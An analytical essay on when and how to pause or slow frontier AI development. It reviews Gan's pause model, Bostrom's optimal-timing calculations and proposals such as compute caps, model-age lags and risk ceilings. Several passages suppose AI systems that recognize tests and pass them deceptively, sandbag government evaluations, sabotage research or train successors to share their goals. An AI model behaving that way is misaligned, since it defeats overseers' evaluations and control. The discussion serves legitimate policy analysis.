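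The plan also relies on the company's computing power doubling every six months, but a company with no customers for two and a half years might struggle to keep buying chips. If computing power did not grow during the year of learning and then grew as usual, repeating the original path would take the full 50%. By Gan's method, the plan would then need a productivity of about 0.78 instead of 0.69.

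### How the results change with other assumptions

In an appendix, Gan tests a 12-month pause in ten versions of the model. Each version has a full-speed risk of 75%, and the pause comes at the best time for that version. During the pause, the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. That computing power keeps growing, so the developer advances faster after the pause than before it. In the main scenario, the pause therefore leaves a risk of about 20%, instead of the 15% it would leave if the developer returned to its original pace.

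| Version of the model | Reduction in risk from the pause (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 54.8 |
| Safety productivity is a quarter as high | 20.8 |
| Safety productivity is half as high | 35.0 |
| Safety productivity is 1.5 times as high | 65.5 |
| Productivity triples as AI becomes more capable | 55.3 |
| Half of early knowledge no longer applies to the final system | 41.9 |
| Learning depends on the amount of safety computing power, not only its share | 67.8 |
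| A fifth of safety computing power also advances capability | 48.7 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after the takeoff period | 54.3 |
| The final system's state risk continues after the takeoff period | 55.5 |

The pause lowers the risk in every version, by 21 to 68 points. Lower productivity shrinks this reduction the most. The joint guarantee is more sensitive to some other assumptions than the pause is.

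Someone who thinks the full-speed risk is much lower than 75% can still use the model. If a 12-month pause at the usual safety share removes the same fraction of the hazard, the risk falls from 25% to 10%, or from 5% to about 2%. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. For a full-speed risk of 5%, that means a ceiling of 0.0018 a month. The delay is then just as long and customers lose just as much from it, but it removes 3 percentage points of risk instead of the 35 it removes when the full-speed risk is 75%.

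If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59 because researchers have more time. But under learn-then-replay, customers lose 43% of the five-year value because they have to wait 48 months for service.

The main scenario assumes that what researchers learn from early systems protects equally well against the last one. Alignment training has a mixed record of carrying over to later systems. If half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end, learn-then-replay works only if research productivity is at least 1.07 times the fitted value, so it fails at the fitted value. If research productivity also triples as AI improves, waiting before pausing can be better. For a 12-month pause after which the developer returns to its original pace, the best start is then month 9.2, which lowers the risk by 3 points more than pausing immediately.

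**Research may not reduce every danger equally.** All ten versions of Gan's model assume that safety research lowers every part of the hazard by the same proportion, but some failures may be much harder to reduce than others. For instance, a system that recognizes every test might behave well in all of the researchers' experiments, so they would never learn how to prevent what it does later. If research could not reduce 10% of the hazard, a 12-month pause at the fitted productivity would leave a risk of 45% instead of 40%, and even unlimited productivity would leave 13%.

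The joint guarantee would fail much sooner. The final system's hazard has to fall about 57-fold to stay below the ceiling. If even 2% of that hazard is impossible to reduce through research, the hazard can fall at most 50-fold, so no amount of research is enough.

**Danger after the takeoff period.** The main scenario assumes that the danger ends when AI beats top human experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can align its successors. The last two rows of the table drop this assumption, and the benefit of the pause hardly changes. One reason is that Gan keeps the overall risk at 75%, so these versions delay some of the danger without adding any. Another is that they assume safety research keeps lowering the hazard after the takeoff period.

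If the hazard stopped falling, extra time at the start would help much less in the long run. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, long-term survival is possible only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. A constant hazard of 0.001 a month would give a 70% chance of catastrophe over a century. The knowledge gained in a 12-month pause, at the fitted productivity, would lower that to 35%, but the risk would still reach 72% over three centuries.

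## What waiting costs

Gan's model treats lost AI services as the price of delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the lives lost while people wait and weighs them against the risk that AI kills everyone, which is what catastrophe means in this section. His argument has four steps:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) nearly everyone now alive will die within decades.
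2. A superintelligence that did what people intended could probably cure most diseases and reverse aging.
3. Anyone who dies before it arrives misses that chance.
4. Delay therefore costs lives, and it is worthwhile only while the added safety is worth more than the lives lost.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one some critics make with Russian roulette, where a person who refuses to play is safe.

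### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest calculation allows only two options, launching a superintelligence today or never building one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

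(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the 1,400 years would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

The comparison behind the 97% figure leaves out launching later at a lower risk, so the figure is no reason to launch today. If the risk fell from 90% now to 10% in five years, waiting would give most people a much better chance of a long life.

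### The best time to launch

Working out how long to wait requires two rates. Let *m* be the rate at which people die while they wait, and *k* the rate at which safety research lowers the risk of a launch, a simple form of Gan's safety productivity. The calculation below simplifies Bostrom's by assuming that nobody dies after a successful launch. The best launch date is then the one that gives people the highest chance of living to see a success. If the risk today is *p*₀, their chance after a wait of *t* years is

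e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))

Suppose the risk has fallen to *p*. Waiting longer costs *m*(1 − *p*) a year, the rate at which people die before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains *kp* a year, the rate at which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain is larger than the cost, so the best time to launch is when they are equal:

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

An average of 40 years left corresponds to an *m* of 1/40, or 0.025. If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

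| Rate at which risk falls (*k*, per year) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Already below the 71% limit | 0 years |
| 0.105 | 19% | 9.1 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

An early launch is best if safety progress is very slow or very fast. If the rate of progress, *k*, is 0.01, a year of research lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, while deaths during that year lower the chance of living to see a success by about 1.25 points. If *k* is 2, the risk falls by 86% in the first year, so little risk is left for further research to remove. The best launch date is latest at rates in between, but with a 50% initial risk, no rate justifies waiting more than about 9.3 years.

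Bostrom's full formula includes deaths after the launch, which changes the 9.1 years to 9.4. The formula gives much longer waits only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For example, the best wait is about 31 years if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years for this case, an error that a commenter pointed out on the forum version of the paper.

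The death rate of 2.5% probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whereas most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. With an *m* of 0.0076 and a *k* of 0.105, the best wait is about 19 years instead of 9. For people now alive, the best wait is somewhere in between, because their death rate will rise as they age.

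### People now alive and people not yet born

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, and extinction would prevent those lives. On this view, ordinary deaths matter much less to the timing, because humanity continues after them. The main risk of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first.

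The formula above covers this case if *m* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If *m* is 0.001 and *k* is 0.105, the best wait is about 38 years, by which time the risk from launching has fallen to 0.9%. If *k* is 0.01 instead, the best wait is 170 years, whereas under the person-affecting calculation it was best to launch immediately.

At today's death rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during a 38-year wait to launch advanced AI. Launching after 9.1 years could save about 1.8 billion of them, but with a 19% risk of killing everyone and preventing all later generations.

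Bostrom used to write mostly from the impersonal view. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. If a good future would last a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point gains ten million years on average, and a delay of a few decades is tiny in comparison. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes, compares the background risk of waiting with the one-time risk of launching advanced AI. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk.

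Even a modest concern for future generations makes a much longer wait worthwhile. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is eight months. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, which would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008.

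### Discounting, better lives and caution

In later versions of Bostrom's model, people may care less about distant years, expect life after superintelligence to be better, or be reluctant to gamble with the years they already have. The waits below come from his formulas, with a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
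| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch is ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| The same discount, life is twice as good, and people are moderately cautious | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone favors waiting because most of the extra 1,360 years are far in the future. But if life after the launch is much better, a higher discount rate can favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner. This effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life. With the 3% discount, a wait of about 3.6 years would be justified even if life after launch were infinitely good.

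To model caution, Bostrom assumes that each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before. He takes the rate of decline, which is fairly mild, from research in health economics. With that much caution and no discounting, a person would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and twice their remaining lifespan, but would accept it for slightly more than 2.5 times. Someone with 40 years left would therefore accept a 50% chance of dying today for a 50% chance of living another 103 years. Many people would probably refuse. Studies of choices about ordinary lifespans are also weak evidence of how people would value their thousandth year.

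### Develop quickly, then pause briefly

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before a superintelligence is technically possible, because researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real system, he expects several stages:

- **Weeks to months of very rapid progress.** Researchers can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with safety work.
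- **About a year of fast progress.** The easiest problems are gone, but researchers still benefit from working on the real system.
- **Several years of moderate progress.** The remaining problems are harder, which roughly cancels out the advantage of having the system.
- **Very slow progress after that.** Further improvement requires basic research or a different kind of AI.

Suppose the risk is 40% when the system first exists, halves in the first three months and halves again over the next year, reaching 10% after 15 months. If it then falls by only 10% a year, waiting another year would remove one percentage point of risk. At the 2.5% death rate, deaths during that year would lower the chance of living to see a success by about 2.25 points, so by this reasoning developers should launch.

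The expected burst of progress also makes research time before it less valuable. If the two halvings happen anyway, an extra year of research beforehand that lowers the risk by a tenth reduces the final risk only from 10% to 9%. Bostrom therefore finds that in many cases the best plan is to reach the burst sooner by developing the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

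The plan depends heavily on the burst, for which there is no direct evidence. Anthropic did not anticipate the break-ins even though it had the finished Mythos 5 to test. A pause of a few weeks would be too short for flaws that take months to find. The pause must also start at the right time. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) notes that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife.

The best length for the pause depends on the death rate while people wait. If AI helped build new weapons before the launch, a longer pause would expose people to more danger. A treatment for aging would make waiting safer. Bostrom estimates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90%, people could wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. With the 3% discount, however, even a large fall in mortality lengthens the best pause only moderately, because people would still be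 impatient for the benefits.

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, and he lists 14 ways a pause could do harm. For example, governments might exempt military projects, a temporary ban might become permanent, or a compute overhang could make progress more dangerous once the pause ended. Several items, including cheating and secret development, are ways a pause could fail. They are reasons to design a pause well, but they do not show that a successful one would be harmful.

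### Launching when the tests look good

Developers can test the system during a pause and launch when they have enough evidence that it is safe, so they do not have to choose the length of the pause in advance. Bostrom models this by assuming that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Research then lowers the risk, and developers run another test each time it has fallen by a further 20%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

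Under these assumptions, passing a single test at the start would lower the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80%. The tests are much less useful for distinguishing similar levels of risk, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

With such tests, the best policy is usually to launch within a year or two, but to wait longer if the system keeps failing. Testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

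These results assume that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. A misaligned AI that recognizes a test might pass it as easily as a safe AI would. In that case, the estimated risk should stay at 50% after a pass, and developers who still treated the risk as 20% would launch too early. The tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

### Objections about values and consent

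The strongest reactions to the paper concerned its ethics. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects that the paper leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to the debate about existential risk. He also worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice and overlook the narrow assumptions behind them.

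In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethical view, so it is useful to know what follows from it. He also argued that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. A critic answered that valuing future people less is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would call it a disaster if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

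Another commenter objected to the 97% figure with a thought experiment. In the simple calculation, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the calculation concerns life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same. His reply implies that life expectancy alone is not enough to decide what risk is acceptable.

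People also want things besides a long and pleasant life. They may want their children to grow up, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they understand. Bostrom agrees that concern for children favors a later launch, but notes that concern for elderly parents favors an earlier one. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. The wish for humanity to continue is harder to fit into his model, and he left it for possible future work on existential risk.

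Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. Bostrom's paper leaves out consent, and the surgery comparison makes this more noticeable because a patient can normally refuse an operation. In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered that analyzing the harms and benefits can inform a decision no matter who should make it. He also expects that the actual process will probably not be fully legitimate, and thinks people should ask how to improve it.

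Getting consent would be difficult partly because people's interests differ. With a 50% initial risk and a *k* of 0.105, the best wait under the simplified formula is about three months for someone with ten years left to live and 12 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. But a young person who dies in a failed launch loses most of a normal life, and some people think missing a normal lifespan is much worse than missing the centuries after it. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could relieve.

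### Whether everyone would live longer

The benefits may also be smaller than Bostrom assumes. In reply to a commenter, he said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily to make a point about life expectancy. The figure matters less in his later models, which discount the value of distant centuries, but those models still assume that a successful launch greatly extends people's lives.

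An effective treatment for aging might not reach everyone. If only 3,000 billionaires received it, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If 1% of people received it, the average would rise from 40 years to 53.6, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never calculation would fall from 97% to 25%. Even a risk within this lower limit could be a bad deal for the other 99%, who would take the same risk and gain nothing.

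Much of the gain may also be possible without superintelligence. Several commenters suggested ordinary research on aging or cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. One objected that Bostrom calculates what would happen if mortality fell without superintelligence but never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He noted that research on aging has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses cryonics, but he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine. If it did, less dangerous systems could provide much of the medical benefit, and the case for launching a superintelligence quickly would be much weaker.

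### Economic growth and existential risk

Economists have asked a similar question about consumption. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He calculates how long a society should use it to maximize the probability of survival multiplied by how much people value their lives.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Suppose also that life is worth 6 units at today's level of consumption, and each year of growth adds 0.1. After *T* years, the expected value is

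e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

Using the AI is worthwhile until life is worth 10 units, when the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction equals the gain from a year's growth. This happens after 40 years, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and the society has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The answer changes a lot if extra consumption loses its value faster. Suppose life is worth 7 − 1/*c* units, where *c* is consumption compared with today. Life is still worth 6 units at today's consumption, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. The best choice is then to use the AI for only about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that once people are cautious enough, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

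Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can, since people who already have plenty to spend may still want more years of life. According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's model, the acceptable total risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality. This makes the medical benefits central to the case for speed. Someone who expects AI mainly to make rich societies richer should accept far less risk than someone who expects it to end aging.

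Jones's basic model assumes that the danger ends when people stop using the AI and that waiting does not make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. The original results contained a programming error. With the corrected code from August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases where it had not been before.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that standing still is not safe once dangerous technology exists, and that growth can lower the total risk in two ways. People spend less time at each dangerous stage, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Suppose a society faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction until it develops better defenses. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%, but if faster growth cuts the time to 50 years, the risk is 4.9%. Risk could rise at first and then fall as societies become wealthier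 and spend more on safety, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

This argument supports faster AI development only indirectly. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that affects all technology equally, including safety technology. Speeding up AI capability alone could shorten the dangerous period, but it could also leave safety research further behind. Wealth also may not make people careful. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early version of the work objected that rich countries may still build dangerous technology if they fear a rival will conquer them. Companies racing to build superintelligence could likewise become very wealthy and still feel unable to spend an extra year on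 safety.

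## When to slow down, and by what rule

If companies or governments win an extra year for safety, its value depends on when they use it. Researchers could use the year now to learn more about today's models. If it came just before AI surpasses human experts, they could study far more dangerous systems and use those systems as research assistants, provided people recognize the moment and can still stop.

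Supporters of pacing disagree about the timing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing down, so that people would have the option. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

### Why later may be better

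The AI Futures Project argues that most of a delay should come late in the takeoff period, because going too fast is riskier then and each month is worth more when smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's model, three-quarters of the cumulative hazard at full speed falls in about the last three months. Bostrom's plan to develop quickly and then pause before deployment relies on similar reasoning.

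A company that stops early can also use up its lead before it builds something more dangerous. Laws have less of this drawback. *Slowing AI*, an older analysis, argues that a policy that slows AI now mostly makes similar policies more likely later. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, so stricter policies may be easier to pass later anyway.

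An early pause also delays finding out where the danger begins, so *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors adjustable measures, such as a limit that rises over time at a rate regulators can change.

Slowing down early has an advantage even if nothing goes wrong, because safety knowledge gained early protects people for longer. Even under the assumptions that favored waiting in Gan's model, waiting lowered the risk by only 3 percentage points more than pausing at once.

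### Why later may be too late

A late slowdown fails if people don't recognize the moment, if they have already lost control, or if they are unable to stop.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. With AI, people may also disagree about where the edge is. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees that AI has fully automated software engineering, AI will have passed more dangerous milestones. In Gan's scenario, a pause due three months before the end of takeoff would miss three-quarters of the danger if it came three months late.

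Control could fail before anyone calls for a pause. An AI that does most of a company's research might train its successor to share its own goals. Pausing after that would not fix the successor, and people might not know that anything was wrong with it.

Even people who see the danger and are still in control may be unable to stop. A rival may have stolen the model, a new government may no longer support stopping, or two countries may need a year to negotiate when they have a month. Westover adds that a company's promise to stop later is hard to believe. Stopping now shows rivals that the company is serious, because it has to give something up.

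An invented example shows how much these failures matter. Suppose an early delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 12 percentage points and an equally long late delay lowers it by 20. Suppose also that people have an 80% chance of recognizing the right moment, a 90% chance of still being in control and an 80% chance of managing to stop. The late delay then happens only 58% of the time and lowers the risk by 11.5 points on average, slightly less than an early delay that people can begin at once.

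Acting early has a downside if the danger turns out to be far away. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Someone who, like Bostrom, counts the people who die waiting for better medicine would not call the stakes of too much regulation minuscule.

In August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project agreed that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which their median estimates put between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to start immediately, partly because early pacing mostly postpones that milestone and does less to lengthen the takeoff period that follows. By December the group had taken a firmer position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the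 best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

The think tank IFP suggests that experts specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would then have a reason to move computing power to customers or safety work. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept this, since they expect no company to reach the threshold. Someone would still have to measure AI progress well enough to know when a company had crossed it.

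### A full stop

The AI Futures Project proposed four rules for pacing American companies, which the government could introduce roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary stop on all work that makes frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. For example, the government could require companies to use their computing power only to serve customers.

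A pause would stop progress at whatever level it had reached, so its benefit depends heavily on when it starts. Inspectors would mainly have to check that a company's chips were idle or working for outside customers. A company could still generate training data to use after the pause, and its staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

This version of the rule also leaves safety researchers without chips, which makes a pause much less useful in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project would like to guarantee a minimum supply of chips for safety research but expects trouble telling that research apart from capability research, so it treats the full stop as a temporary measure.

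### Minimum shares of computing power

Under the second rule, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capability, about as much as using another 5% of the computing power for capability research would.

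Larsen and Dean, two members of the group, later proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which would cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. In their example, a company without pacing uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

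Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives a rough idea of the immediate effect of such a cap. Software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Suppose a company cuts capability research from 64% to 15% of its computing power. If it keeps the same amount of research labor, software progress falls by 48%. If AI does all the research and runs on the same reduced computing power, labor falls too, and progress falls by 77%. Tadepalli also argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, because the company would have added computing power to make use of faster researchers. If so, limiting computing power slows progress substantially.

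The rule slows progress as soon as it starts, so much of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. To enforce it, auditors need a record of every job a company runs, including how long it ran, on which chips, and whether it served capability research. In the longer web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that supposedly do not advance capability.

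Companies would have several ways around the rule:

- **Outside help.** Another firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.
- **Relabeling.** A company could call capability research safety research. If it has to publish the code and results, however, it pays for the research while its rivals share the benefit. Publication also has a cost, because companies may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to protect them, which makes the experiments less relevant.
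- **Hidden ability.** The government might tighten the shares as models improve, so a company could train its models to do badly on the government's tests. Auditors could give the models extra training on the tested tasks to see whether they suddenly do much better.

Some of this can happen without a deliberate lie, because staff who want more computing power will resolve doubtful cases in their own favor. Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% on capability, or 40% more than the rule allows.

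### Older models for AI research

The third rule restricts which models a company may use to develop new ones. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should use only models at least nine months old for this work. They could still train and sell newer models.

This rule slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. If time horizons double every seven months, the newest model's horizon is about 2.4 times as long as that of a nine-month-old model. If they double every 3.6 months, it is 5.7 times as long. So people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have little reason to object to the rule. The rule also delays when models become capable enough to sabotage AI research, and it probably gives the public access to new models before companies use them to build the next ones.

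Auditors have to know how old each model is and whether a given use counts as AI research. A company might claim that a model finished training months ago when the company has been updating it ever since. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies file a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, the numbers it learned in training, so any later change would be detectable. The company could use that version only for safety testing during a waiting period, which would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90. Training could continue during this period, because blocking it would let unused algorithmic improvements pile up.

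A company could also run a new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about the age of models requires a full account of computing power.

Short waiting periods achieve little. Amodei has proposed an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and has committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. Lifland's estimates, which are medians with wide uncertainty, assume a company waits this long for every improvement throughout takeoff.

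| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By comparison, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. The length of a pause therefore poorly predicts how much time it gains.

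In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo conclude that the best policy would limit both computing power and the age of models, because a compute cap has an immediate effect and a deployment lag has longer-term benefits. Starting in April 2027, a California bill, SB 27, would impose both limits on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the bill could meaningfully slow AI down, though they advised an organization that co-sponsors it.

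### A limit on assessed risk

The fourth rule limits the danger itself rather than things that contribute to it, as the other three do. Several outside organizations with employee-level access to a company would estimate the probability that its operations cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. In the AI Futures Project's example, the limit averages about 1% a month for each of three companies and is higher late in takeoff.

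A 1% monthly risk is very high. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

If the assessors are right, the rule slows companies most where the danger is greatest and lets them continue when they have good evidence of safety. In August, the AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal system. But the rule requires assessors to give a numerical estimate of the risk of something that has never happened, and companies would press them for a low estimate. Companies might also avoid tests in which their models could misbehave. A government could use the rule to punish a company it dislikes, since it is hard to prove that a judgment about risk was biased.

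Westover argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to rely on yet. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. When the arguments are unclear and stopping is expensive, auditors will probably let companies continue, and the companies will gain a stamp of approval. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer a six-month lag, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a limit on the computing power used for that research.

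Westover also objects that blocking dangerous deployments does nothing about stolen algorithms. This objection applies mainly to a narrower rule under which auditors judge one model at a time. The August proposal covers a company's whole operation, so assessors could in principle consider the risk of theft.

The choice between limiting computing power and limiting risk also determines what a government can promise. Gan notes that fixed shares set the development dates, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk ceiling fixes the risk while the length of the delay varies, and assessors have to act in time because a pause cannot undo an earlier breach.

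### Computing power that piles up

Companies may have more chips at the end of a pause than they had at the start. This compute overhang could let them catch up quickly once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a six-month pause delays everything by six months, or it might catch up to where it would have been without the pause. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between.

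The problem is much larger for a long pause. *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence by about a decade. Software progress pauses around 2030, but computing power keeps growing. The researcher Tom Davidson, who gave feedback on a draft, compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder inside a city trying to keep out a fire.

Davidson starts from the plan's own figures, in which total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5). By 2040, after four steps, it would be about 600 times as fast, and an explosion that would have taken a year could be over in less than a day.

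Under the deal, companies can research new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms add to the danger because a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. To prevent this, the plan lets each side destroy the other's data centers if the other side cheats.

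However, some research steps take a fixed amount of calendar time. More chips will not shorten an experiment that has to run for a week, and researchers may need its result before they can design the next experiment. The table shows what happens if such steps make up 10% of a one-year explosion and everything else speeds up as Davidson calculates.

| When the deal breaks down | Speed-up | If everything speeds up | If 10% takes fixed time |
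|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 25-fold | About 15 days | About 50 days |
| 2040 | 600-fold | About 15 hours | About 37 days |

With these fixed steps, seven more years of chip growth shorten the explosion by only 13 days. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives another reason for doubt, which is that research teams may duplicate each other's work, so doubling the inputs to research need not double progress. The fivefold estimate already allows for some waste, but nobody has tested whether it holds when computing power grows 10,000-fold. Still, even 37 days would be far too short to find the kind of flaw that took Anthropic seven months.

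A short domestic pause creates much less overhang. Gan assumes fourfold growth for a one-year pause, which would make an intelligence explosion about 2.6 times as fast by the same estimate.

### Pausing software or pausing hardware

Governments could avoid most of the overhang by banning new chip factories and extra computing power while letting software improve slowly, which is the reverse of the approach in AI 2040. If the deal broke down, nobody would have 10,000 times as many chips to use.

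A hardware freeze would probably slow software progress too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that, in a simple model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons. But the model assumes that AI cannot improve its own software fast enough to keep progress going without more chips. A hardware freeze could not prevent that kind of self-improvement, so governments would need to limit software research as well.

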